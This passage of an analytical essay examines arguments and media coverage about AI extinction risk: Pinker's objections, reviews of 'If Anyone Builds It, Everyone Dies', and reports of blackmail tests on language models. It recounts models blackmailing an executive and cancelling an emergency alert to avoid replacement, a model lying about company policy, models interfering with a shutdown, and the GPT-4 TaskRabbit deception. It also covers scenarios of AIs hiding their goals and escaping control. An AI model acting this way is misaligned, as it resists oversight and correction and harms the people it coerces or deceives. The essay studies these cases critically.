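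In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, comparing such a debate to a duel. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and his first example was the paperclip maximizer that turns human bodies into raw material. This is close to Yudkowsky's line that an AI could use our atoms for something else, and Pinker does not describe the machine as hating people.

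Pinker's reason, in the passage that ArtsJournal reposted, is that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal, including not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". But "stupid" is the wrong word by his own premises. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, he wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and that the same basketball strategy can be smart for a team trying to win and stupid for one trying to lose. By that standard, a machine that converted the Earth into paperclips would be extremely intelligent relative to its goal.

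The objection is stronger as a claim about engineers. Pinker adds that such a system is unlike anything a technologically sophisticated society would "invent and empower". He also treats "attain a goal" as shorthand for balancing many goals that trade off against each other. This challenges step 2, and also step 1 insofar as the argument involves a machine that maximizes one outcome. In the worked example, the system would choose the harmless plan A if its makers managed to give human welfare a weight above about 0.06.

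Russell's point about omitted variables still applies, because a list of ten goals can omit something else people need. Listing a goal also doesn't ensure that a trained neural network will pursue it. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict on their exchange, describes Alexander as believing that a machine can have goals "beyond what its builders intended". Pinker's objection therefore depends on how well training works, which is an empirical question. His remark that nobody would choose to build a paperclip maximizer doesn't settle that question, since proponents don't expect anyone to build one on purpose.

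In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that engineers develop AI gradually, test it before use and keep adjusting it, as they do with other technology. He wrote that the takeover stories require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. He made a milder version of the argument to Aaronson, saying that each hazard calls for its own "policies and patches", just as falls, fires and drownings do. He had in mind mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and systems that bad actors use to deceive.

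This is a serious objection to step 2, because a wrong goal does little harm if the makers find it in time. MIRI answers that a capable system with the wrong goals would behave well until it no longer had to. The AI does this in one ending of "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Alexander co-wrote. As Pinker (2026) recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, it waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it kills anyone. If that can happen, passing a test is weak evidence of safety. But the answer also makes the argument harder to refute. Both good and bad behaviour in tests would then count in its favour, so Pinker can fairly ask what result would count against it.

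According to Robbins, he also thinks that AI's reliance on humans for chips and electricity is insurance against apocalypse. Alexander, by contrast, expects people to hand the power over. In "AI 2027", the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases biological weapons. In this scenario, dependence on people only delays the killing, and the disagreement is about whether anyone would let the factories be built.

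### Intelligence as a quantity

Pinker's longest-running objection is to the idea that a machine could simply have more intelligence than people do. This bears on step 5, the claim that the system is capable enough to prevail. He told Aaronson in June 2022 that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that engineers will therefore produce better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

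Aaronson's counterexample was an AI that says whatever Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with equally fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, it would soon be the predominant intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson wanted to show that something could plainly count as superintelligent, which leaves only the engineering question of whether anyone can build it. He didn't expect engineers to build AI by copying brains.

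Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, and that speeding up a simulated Einstein would only have produced his bad advice sooner, such as his proposal for world peace through a world government. Pinker also argued that a constant speed-up is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If every added element doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up lets a scientist search theories with only about ten more elements, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. Aaronson called this argument a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for skipping most of the candidates.

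The third reply is the best one. Science has to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". A simple formula shows how much this matters. If e is the share of research time that goes on experiments, and only the thinking gets faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e) / 1000).

If experiments take up half of research time, much faster thinking makes science only about twice as fast, and if they take up a tenth, about ten times as fast. Pinker is right that the thousandfold figure is misleading, and MIRI concedes the point about experiments. But step 5 requires only an advantage large enough to prevail over people, and nobody knows whether a twofold or tenfold speedup would be enough.

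*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) continued the debate in July with a question from the blogger Sarah Constantin. Pinker has long defended *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from people's correlated scores on different mental tests. Constantin asked why it couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker answered that *g* is a statistical summary of differences among people and, like an overall rating of cars, doesn't explain how the engine works. He said it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. He compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", since anyone can define Superman and would recognize him, but no physiology could produce him.

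Aaronson noticed that this changed Pinker's claim from superintelligence being meaningless to its being physically unachievable. The new claim leaves open why human brains should be near the physical limit, given that the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted their size. MIRI makes a related point with Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But this example doesn't show that skill in one field brings skill in others, so Pinker could count a Go program as one more gadget.

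Pinker repeated his objection in the September 2026 letter, adding that the scenarios treat superintelligence as "perfect omniscience" and that any real system needs observation and experiment to learn about the world. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that he needed only a modest claim: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and they will eventually surpass people. He expects progress to level off at some point but sees no compelling reason to think it will stop just below human ability. Models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without special training. Alexander cites studies that found a similar general factor across animal species.

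Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders of GPT-3, which could fail to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 managed the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Alexander slightly simplifies Pinker's answer, which was "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Pinker added that even success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. Still, he expected the blunders to continue, and models that improve at many tasks together are hard to describe as a collection of separate gadgets.

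The part about experiments has held up better. A mathematical proof doesn't have to wait for a laboratory, so solving Navier–Stokes is little evidence of how fast an AI could develop new weapons or factories. But "perfect omniscience" is also a misreading of the indifference argument, since no step of it requires a machine that knows everything.

### Long chains and precise odds

Pinker also accuses people who discuss existential threats from AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). The blogger who quoted him called him harsh but held a similar view.

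This objection doesn't depend on what the machine wants, and arithmetic gives it some force. The probability that all five steps hold is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the probability of one step given the steps before it. If each is 0.5, P is about 3%. According to Pinker's November essay, Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. If the five steps were the only route to extinction, he would need an average of roughly 0.72 to 0.80 per step. Someone who finds each step more likely than not can therefore still consistently think extinction unlikely.

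The formula doesn't settle what the numbers should be. Proponents think several steps are close to certain once the earlier ones hold, and AI could also cause extinction by other routes, such as misuse. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". That is a fair comment on their precision, but it applies equally to a confident estimate near zero.

### The AI industry's story

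Other critics reject the risk without discussing the machine. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball responds to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ball argues that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity and that journalists let it set the terms of the debate. He says technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations most people cannot understand, and presented technical progress as a law of nature. He thinks the right response is to dispute this framing rather than the probabilities.

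In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) makes the related charge that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

In his post on corporate plots, Alexander uses two main kinds of evidence to answer three cruder versions, in which companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors.

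- Researchers outside the companies worry too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.
- Company leaders worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology.

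This is strong evidence against a deliberate plot. It is weaker against Ball, who thinks technology companies have been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". A sincere believer can still repeat a self-serving story. Both writers cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but for opposite purposes. Ball counts him among the people who make the technology, while Alexander counts him as independent because he left Google in 2023.

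The history of the indifference argument favours Alexander, since Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all published versions of it before OpenAI existed. A stronger reason to resist Ball's conclusion is that the source of an argument doesn't determine whether it is sound. Companies could be exploiting the fear of extinction even if all five steps are true. Ball's objection can still lower the weight we give to testimony. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god", by Ball's account. Viewers heard a respected expert's estimate without his reasons, and Ball is right that someone should have asked for them.

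Suspicion of financial motives also applies to both sides. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups want AI left unregulated, and are therefore promoting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. If financial motives discredited a speaker, readers would have to discount much of what both sides say, and they would still need to examine the steps of the argument.

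### Which objections survive

By November 2026 Pinker was describing the machine's motive accurately. His essay opens with the passage from "AI 2027" in which the AI kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment". This harm is instrumental and involves no hatred or lust for power, so an argument about testosterone doesn't address it.

The older reply is still used to introduce Pinker to audiences. Shermer (2026) uses three questions to advertise their interview, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an episode of Skeptic magazine's podcast released four days after the essay. The first is whether greater intelligence comes "with a desire for power". Yudkowsky and Bostrom could answer no and keep their whole argument. The other two are what "superintelligence" means and where the estimates of extinction come from. Both would need answers even if everyone agreed that the machine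 wished people no harm. So would Pinker's question about why engineers couldn't find and correct a wrong goal in time, which the advertisement leaves out.

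## How reviewers restated a bestselling book and a documentary

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes MIRI's case to general readers. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). The reporters who covered Hawking's Reddit session had a few sentences to work from, but the book's reviewers had the whole argument. Their summaries are a good test of whether people restate the indifference argument accurately after reading a full explanation of it.

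### How the book words the motive

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the sense of step 1, to describe what a system does, not what it feels. Kraus (2025) quotes their main example in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare. When the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, they write, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win". They add in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, that an AI may or may not have human-style desires.

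The fifth chapter, "Its Favorite Things", explains why such a system would kill people. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, quotes the chapter's central passage. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil "strange alien purposes", so an AI would no more happen to create one than people happen to build their homes with a prime number of stones. Builders have nothing against prime numbers, but they don't count the stones, so most houses don't have a prime number of them. The analogy illustrates step 3 well, in which the AI's goals give people no weight, but it leaves out step 4, because builders don't destroy the houses that do have a prime number of stones.

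The rest of the chapter replies to five hopes, which Collier lists: people might be useful to the AI, they might trade with it, they might make good pets, it might have a use for some other variant of humans, or it might not care enough to kill anyone. The last hope comes from readers who understand that the AI is indifferent and find this reassuring.

Parts of the book could still lead a reader to see malice in the AI. *Resources for Chapter 5* lists "What motive would AI have for wiping us out?" among the questions the chapter answers, and people know the word "motive" from murder trials. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that secretly copies itself out of its makers' control and starts a pandemic. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the virus, which seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that humanity turns to the superintelligence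 for cures. The harm is instrumental, since it makes sick people depend on the AI, but in most novels a character who poisoned people so that they would need the cure would be the villain.

### Five reviews compared

The table codes five full-length reviews using the questions proposed earlier for news articles. The reviews were picked by hand, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, and four of the five come from outlets that follow AI or policy closely.

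| Review | Steps restated | Motive given to the AI | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier, Asterisk | 2, 3, 5; 1 and 4 briefly | Indifference | The book never defends the rapid progress behind step 5 |
| The Argument | All five | Indifference | The book barely argues that a superintelligence must have long-term goals |
| Kraus, Lawfare | 1, 2, 3, 5; 4 only in the plot of the Sable story | Indifference, though "malice" appears later | Steps 2 and 5 remain open |
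| Transformer | 2 and 5; 1 implied; 3 and 4 only as goals that differ and conflict | None stated | Different goals need not lead to extermination |
| Williams, The Earthbound Report | 2, 3, 4; 1 and 5 implied | Indifference, in words that suggest greed | A superintelligence might have no drive to consume |

None of the five reviewers attributes hatred to the AI. Collier writes, "This isn't because the AI will be malicious." She expects something "incomprehensibly alien" instead, and quotes Yudkowsky's old line about atoms. The Argument's reviewer writes that AIs "don't need to hate us" and need only have things to get done and no active wish to protect people.

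The Argument's review blurs the distinction between harm as a side effect and harm as a means to an end. The reviewer writes that most courses of action would kill everyone "just as a side effect", and gives three examples: using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, producing a lot of waste heat, and ensuring that nobody builds another AI. Only the third would be a means to an end, so the review describes instrumental harm as accidental, much as the Independent did with Hawking's ants.

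Kraus explains the book's use of "want" more carefully than any of the other reviewers, noting that the AI's goals are not goals "in some special emotional sense". Later he proposes using cheap language models to monitor more advanced systems "for signs of malice", which would make it harder for "a Machiavellian AI" to scheme. A monitor that looked for hostility would not flag an indifferent system. Kraus's monitors might work anyway, because he wants them to read the system's memories, outputs and emails, where a secret plan could show up whatever the motive. Like Caplan, Kraus understands the argument, but he brings in the word "malice" when he turns to the remedy, which is also where Caplan's post went wrong.

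*Book review* (Williams, 2026), published on a site about sustainable living, comes closest to changing the AI's motive. The review begins accurately, describing humanity as "at best an irrelevance" to the machine and at worst a threat to its plans. It also distinguishes between the AI destroying people on purpose and destroying them by taking the water and air they need. But Williams explains this by saying that the superintelligence "will want the earth for itself", then asks why it should share a drive to maximize consumption, which might be "the default setting of American capitalism".

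Williams makes the same reply as Pinker, but about greed instead of dominance. Williams treats gathering resources as a trait that some cultures have and a machine might lack, but in step 4 it follows from having almost any goal. The book presumably made this point, since Williams reports that the AI would have reasons to remove people, but the reviewer came away with a picture of something greedy.

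Transformer's *Book Review* also objects to step 4. Its reviewer accepts that a superintelligence would probably have goals very different from ours but finds no satisfactory explanation of why those goals would lead to our extermination. The reviewer argues that people keep monkeys around even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. A reader commented that the book's online supplement answers the same question about horses, and that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species as a side effect.

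The reply shows how much damage a species can do without hostility. It doesn't fully answer the reviewer, because people aren't completely indifferent to monkeys. Some pay for reserves, and many would be sorry if monkeys disappeared. The monkeys' survival is therefore better evidence about agents that care a little, the case Christiano raised against Soares, than about agents that don't care at all.

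Reviewers had the most trouble with step 4, as did the reporters who covered Hawking. Kraus gives no reason for it outside his summary of the Sable story, Transformer's reviewer thinks the book lacks one, and Williams turns it into an appetite. A press release had cut Hawking's relevant answers before some reporters saw them, but these reviewers had read the book, so cutting can't be the whole explanation. Step 4 may be harder to grasp than the others, because in ordinary life a creature that takes everything usually does so out of greed.

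### Headlines and shorter notices

The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky under the headline "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". In the opening, which the blogger Currier reproduces, the writer recalls Yudkowsky giving them a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and adds, "I didn't take it personally." The joke fits an argument in which AI kills people without having anything against them. The Times review, by Stephen Marche, covered the book along with two others. Simanaitis (2025), in *A.I. Primers*, gives its headline as "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?", which assigns the bots no motive and treats people as an equal threat.

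Several other writers put the blame on people. The India's World review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes humanity as on the brink of "accidental self-destruction", and the reviewer in Arc writes of halting AI before humanity "foolishly commits suicide". The Argument uses the phrase "self-inflicted meteor". Penguin, the British publisher, calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" in its blurb for the book.

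These images distort the argument less than a Terminator picture does. Steps 1 and 2 are about people building something whose goals they cannot set, and a phrase like "self-destruction" keeps attention on those people. India's World also uses "accidental" accurately, because it applies the word to the people who make the AI, while The Independent had applied it to the killing. But these images leave out almost everything about the machine, including why it would do any harm.

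Reviewers also repeatedly compare AI to a god. The subheading of *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), in the New Statesman, partly attributes Yudkowsky's fear to "a very modern fear of a techno-deity". Williams writes of "the machine God", and The Argument refers to "a computer god". The comparison need not suggest hatred, since people in the survey of minds described earlier thought of God as planning a great deal and feeling little. In the New Statesman, it makes the fear sound religious, so a reader may see no need to examine the steps of the argument.

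Other reviews focus on the authors or the quality of the book. The Atlantic titled Adam Becker's hostile review "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", a title Karpf mentions with approval in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but "not well developed", and its reviewer is especially scornful of the book's geopolitics. The reviewer for The Listener, in New Zealand, raises the problem of losing control of AI, which requires no view about its motives. The reviewer observes that people can retrain AIs or turn them off for now because they are smarter than the machines, and asks what happens when that stops being true.

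A year later, Fortune magazine published *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), whose headline calls him an "AI kills all humans guy". The headline omits all five steps and keeps only the outcome. A coder should still mark the motive as "none".

### Must a superintelligence want anything?

In its blurb for the book, Penguin asks of superintelligence, "Will it want to? Will it want anything at all?" The first question sounds as if it is about malice. The second is about step 1, which is where the best criticism of the book starts.

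The Argument's reviewer finds three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The reviewer also finds an implicit premise underlying these, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer suggests that most people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a much better ChatGPT, which answers questions brilliantly and has no other aims, rather than imagining that they could build Skynet and outsmart it.

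Williams and Pinker deny that an AI would have a particular human desire. Reviewers who raise this objection instead accept that an AI with long-term goals and no concern for people would be deadly, but ask why an AI must have such goals. They have understood the argument about motives and found a gap in the step before it.

The book does argue for part of the premise in its third chapter, "Learning to Want". As Kraus summarizes the argument, training rewards success, and the habits that bring success look like wanting. A chess engine learns to protect its queen because engines that do so win more often. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want".

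*The Road to Wanting*, published online, describes the stages by which a system comes to want things. It starts with a thermostat, which keeps a room within a narrow range of temperatures under many conditions and so behaves a little as if it wanted something. But a thermostat can't predict consequences, search for actions that lead to the ones it prefers, or learn from how events turn out, all of which planning requires. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it never detects the error, however long the heating runs. On this account, wanting grows by degrees as a system gains these abilities, and developers who want a capable system have to add them.

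Soares had defended a stronger link before the book appeared. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he observed that the AI of the time was poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little behaviour that resembled desire. He claimed that these were "more-or-less the same fact", so an AI that became good at long tasks would come to want things too.

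A reader objected with a thought experiment in which a system that is very good at telling you which action would produce the most X is then asked which would produce the most Y. If skill at planning brings a goal of its own, that goal should influence both answers. If it doesn't, the system will plan for whichever one it is asked about without having either as a goal.

Stockfish, the book's example, looks for the best move for whichever side has the turn and does nothing to keep itself running after checkmate. So it wants to win in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares define, but it has no goal that outlasts the game. The example supports their definition but doesn't show that a more general system would acquire lasting goals, which is the premise The Argument's reviewer finds missing.

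MIRI's best answer is that a system that reliably overcomes obstacles on long tasks may treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. This makes lasting goals plausible but not certain. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote only that superintelligence is "very likely" to exhibit goal-oriented behaviour, but the book's title includes no such qualification.

Collier notes that every major AI lab is explicitly trying to build systems that form goals and carry out long-term plans. Kraus adds that businesses want autonomous agents because they might be profitable. The Argument's reviewer agrees that companies are trying to build more than a better ChatGPT, and points out that even answering a question in a browser can require a research plan and several attempts. If companies build goal-directed systems on purpose, step 1 holds for those systems whether or not intelligence requires goals.

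The objection that a superintelligence need not have long-term goals still affects the remedy. If it must have them, the only safe course is to build none. Yudkowsky and Soares propose this, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024. If it need not, governments could in principle allow powerful systems that answer questions and restrict those that act on their own. The Argument's reviewer still reaches a position close to theirs, calling it outrageous that anyone is trying to build superintelligence.

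Collier finds a similar gap in the book's account of why people get only one chance. In Collier's view, the account depends on AI jumping quickly from below human ability to far above it, an idea that gets two sentences in the introduction. With gradual progress, researchers could learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky replied to an early version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. Kraus also finds no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to kill everyone.

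Collier also doubts that AI would be as alien as the book expects. Today's systems learn from human writing, and when they have acted against people's interests, their apparent motives have been easy to recognize. Even the book's own example of strangeness, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona Sydney, showed a familiar human emotion when its messages turned jealous and angry after it failed to break up a reporter's marriage. Collier argues that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. But the example also makes it harder to insist that AI could only ever be indifferent, because a system that can imitate jealousy can presumably imitate spite.

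Readers disagree about how clearly the book makes its case. The Argument's reviewer was exasperated at having to "reconstruct half its argument" and searched the online notes for one missing step. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider* reports that its writer, who had wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's views, "mostly got it".

### *The AI Doc*

The same argument reached cinemas in 2026 in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Its director, Daniel Roher, investigates the risks of AI while preparing for the birth of a child. According to *MIRI Newsletter 125*, the film was an official selection at the Sundance and SXSW festivals, and Daniel Kwan, a producer of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, was on the producing team. Yudkowsky is among the people interviewed. Two members of MIRI's staff gave interviews, but MIRI had no part in the production.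 MIRI now advertises the film at the top of its website.

In a documentary, unlike in a review, Yudkowsky can make the point about motives in his own words, but the editor decides how many steps of the argument to keep. The film's story is also about a father's state of mind, and the word "apocaloptimist", which combines apocalypse with optimist, describes how a person feels about the future. An audience could therefore follow the whole film without working out what the machine would want.

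### The authors a year later

On 16 September 2026, exactly a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) looked back at the book's reception in a LessWrong post of the same name. They called the book an instant bestseller and noted that its admirers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A congressman had held it up in the chamber. They celebrated "still being alive and fighting" by giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

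MIRI had also been pleased with the book's reach nine months earlier. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reports that millions of people had watched interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares, and that ideas such as "grown, not crafted" were increasingly part of public discussion. That phrase summarizes step 2, which all five reviewers in the table restated without difficulty. Sales, views and endorsements show that people heard the warning, but not whether they came away thinking the AI would be indifferent, greedy or cruel.

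MIRI's own publicity has since become shorter. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign with Don't Panic, including a video intended for cinemas. On LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the video calls superintelligence a threat to everything we love without defining it or explaining why it would be a threat. Viewers would learn that extinction is bad, which they already thought. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, saw no problem with this because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of AI killing people. Many of them will have got that idea from the Terminator films.

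## Blackmail tests, "evil" personas and runaway agents in the news

The indifference argument is about hypothetical systems, but since 2025 AI companies and researchers have reported that real models threatened people, wrote hostile things about them or broke into computers. A journalist who writes about a blackmailing AI may now be accurately describing a transcript. Whether these reports support the malice framing depends on why the models acted as they did, which is much harder to establish than what they did.

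### The blackmail tests

Anthropic reported the first of these results in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* describes how testers made the model an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

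In June, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* reports that Claude controlled an email account and had a prompt to "promote American industrial competitiveness". The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

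The researchers varied whether the company threatened to replace the model and whether the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Either condition was enough to produce harmful behaviour. Some models blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have had the same goal. A more extreme version put the executive's life in danger in a server room and let the model cancel the emergency alert. Most models cancelled it, though Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

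*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that the models hadn't stumbled into blackmail but had "calculated it as the optimal path". GPT-4.5's written reasoning described using the affair as "the best strategic move". This is instrumental harm, and it closely matches step 4 of the indifference argument, in which almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown.

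Claude Opus 4's behavior when testers gave it more options also counts against malice. It showed a "strong preference" for ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The malicious system in the earlier worked example picks the most harmful plan even though a harmless one would produce more. Opus 4, by contrast, mostly turned to blackmail only when the sole alternative was to accept its replacement.

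One run is harder to explain this way. Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about the affair instead of threatening him, and falsely claimed that company policy required it. A blackmailer who reveals the secret loses that leverage, so a person who did this might look vindictive. But the model could also have been trying to discredit the executive before 5 p.m., and we can't tell from one run which explanation is right.

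### Whether a scripted situation reveals a motive

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, objected to this kind of evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped a chimpanzee called Nim would learn to form sentences. When he reviewed videos of Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the chimpanzee's signs.

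Summerfield and colleagues think the blackmail scenario prompted the models in a similar way, because it put them under strong pressure and left them no other way to reach the goal. They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. They also suggest a control experiment in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. It might sometimes recommend the other, just as a model sometimes finishes its task instead of obeying an order to shut down. The dessert model wouldn't seem like a threat to humanity, so some of the apparent menace in the shutdown test comes from the story the test uses.

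This is a good objection to the claim that the tests revealed a standing desire to blackmail people, but it is weaker against Anthropic's conclusion that its safety training had failed. Nobody had told the models to threaten anyone, and a well-trained model shouldn't do so even in an implausible story. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, called the behaviour "a failure of model training" because it continued after the researchers explicitly told the models not to use personal affairs as leverage. Such instructions reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

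Claude also blackmailed more often when it concluded the situation was real (55.1%) than when it concluded it was being tested (6.5%). If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect the reverse. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model concluded rather than assigning these beliefs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic has since accepted much of the role-playing explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and didn't cover situations where it could act through software tools. It therefore defaulted to behaving like the AIs in such stories, which it had learned about in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. The researchers think it learned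 much of this behavior from science fiction.

In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training models on stories about well-behaved AIs made misbehaviour less common, even though none of the stories were written about blackmail. Training on such stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

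Showing the model examples of good conduct in very similar scenarios lowered misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, less than expected. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company adds that its checks still can't rule out a model taking catastrophic actions in other circumstances.

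These experiments show that stories can change a model's behaviour, but not that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. Aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. If the explanation is right, the model was continuing a familiar plot in which its character wanted to survive. The danger would remain, because a model that plays a blackmailer and has access to a real email account sends real threats.

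In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found other harmful behaviour in staged tests of newer models. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not accurately show why it acted.

### How "evil" moved from the stories to the machine

Most early headlines about the tests included the model's reason for acting, and so presented its behavior as a means to an end. The BBC's includes the condition "if told it will be removed", Nolan's refers to a threat to the models' "goals or existence", and Live Science's says that a threatened chatbot will lie and cheat "in an effort to stop you". Nolan's headline doesn't mention that the test restricted the models' options, which changes what a 96% blackmail rate means. Her article does, quoting the researchers' admission that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

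An AFP story in Fortune (2025) made the model sound angry. It said that Claude "lashed back" by blackmailing an engineer, and referred to "troubling outbursts", although the models' reasoning was about delaying a shutdown. The story also presented the behaviour as calculated, quoting an expert who called such behaviour a "very strategic kind of deception". It described the engineer, who existed only in the emails, as a real victim.

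Some of the hostile vocabulary came from the researchers. Anthropic used the phrase "malicious insider behavior", which Fortune (2026) repeated in an article on a later study, under the heading "Mounting evidence of rogue AI". In computer security, a malicious insider is someone who deliberately misuses access to an organization's systems, for revenge, money or any other reason. Outside that field, "malicious" implies ill will. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) wrote that the models devised "malicious plans to ensure their continued existence", using a word for ill will to describe plans with an instrumental motive.

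In the later study that Fortune was covering, models disobeyed instructions and interfered with a shutdown to preserve another AI model. The study is an odd fit for the heading because, if we read a human motive into this behavior, it looks more like loyalty than hatred.

Summerfield and colleagues found an earlier example of a story changing as people retold it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and posing as a blind person to deceive them. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model, which couldn't browse by itself. Without those details, the model seems to have thought of the whole scheme.

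The clearest malice framing came a year after the tests, when Anthropic published its explanation. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", using "evil" to describe how people have written about AI. Siddell (2026), in the GB News article *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, applied the word to Claude, saying it had turned evil "from reading too much sci-fi" and had "turned its ire on a user". The article quotes Anthropic's sentence correctly and mentions that the company in the tests was fictional, but its headline and opening give the AI a hatred that Anthropic had not reported.

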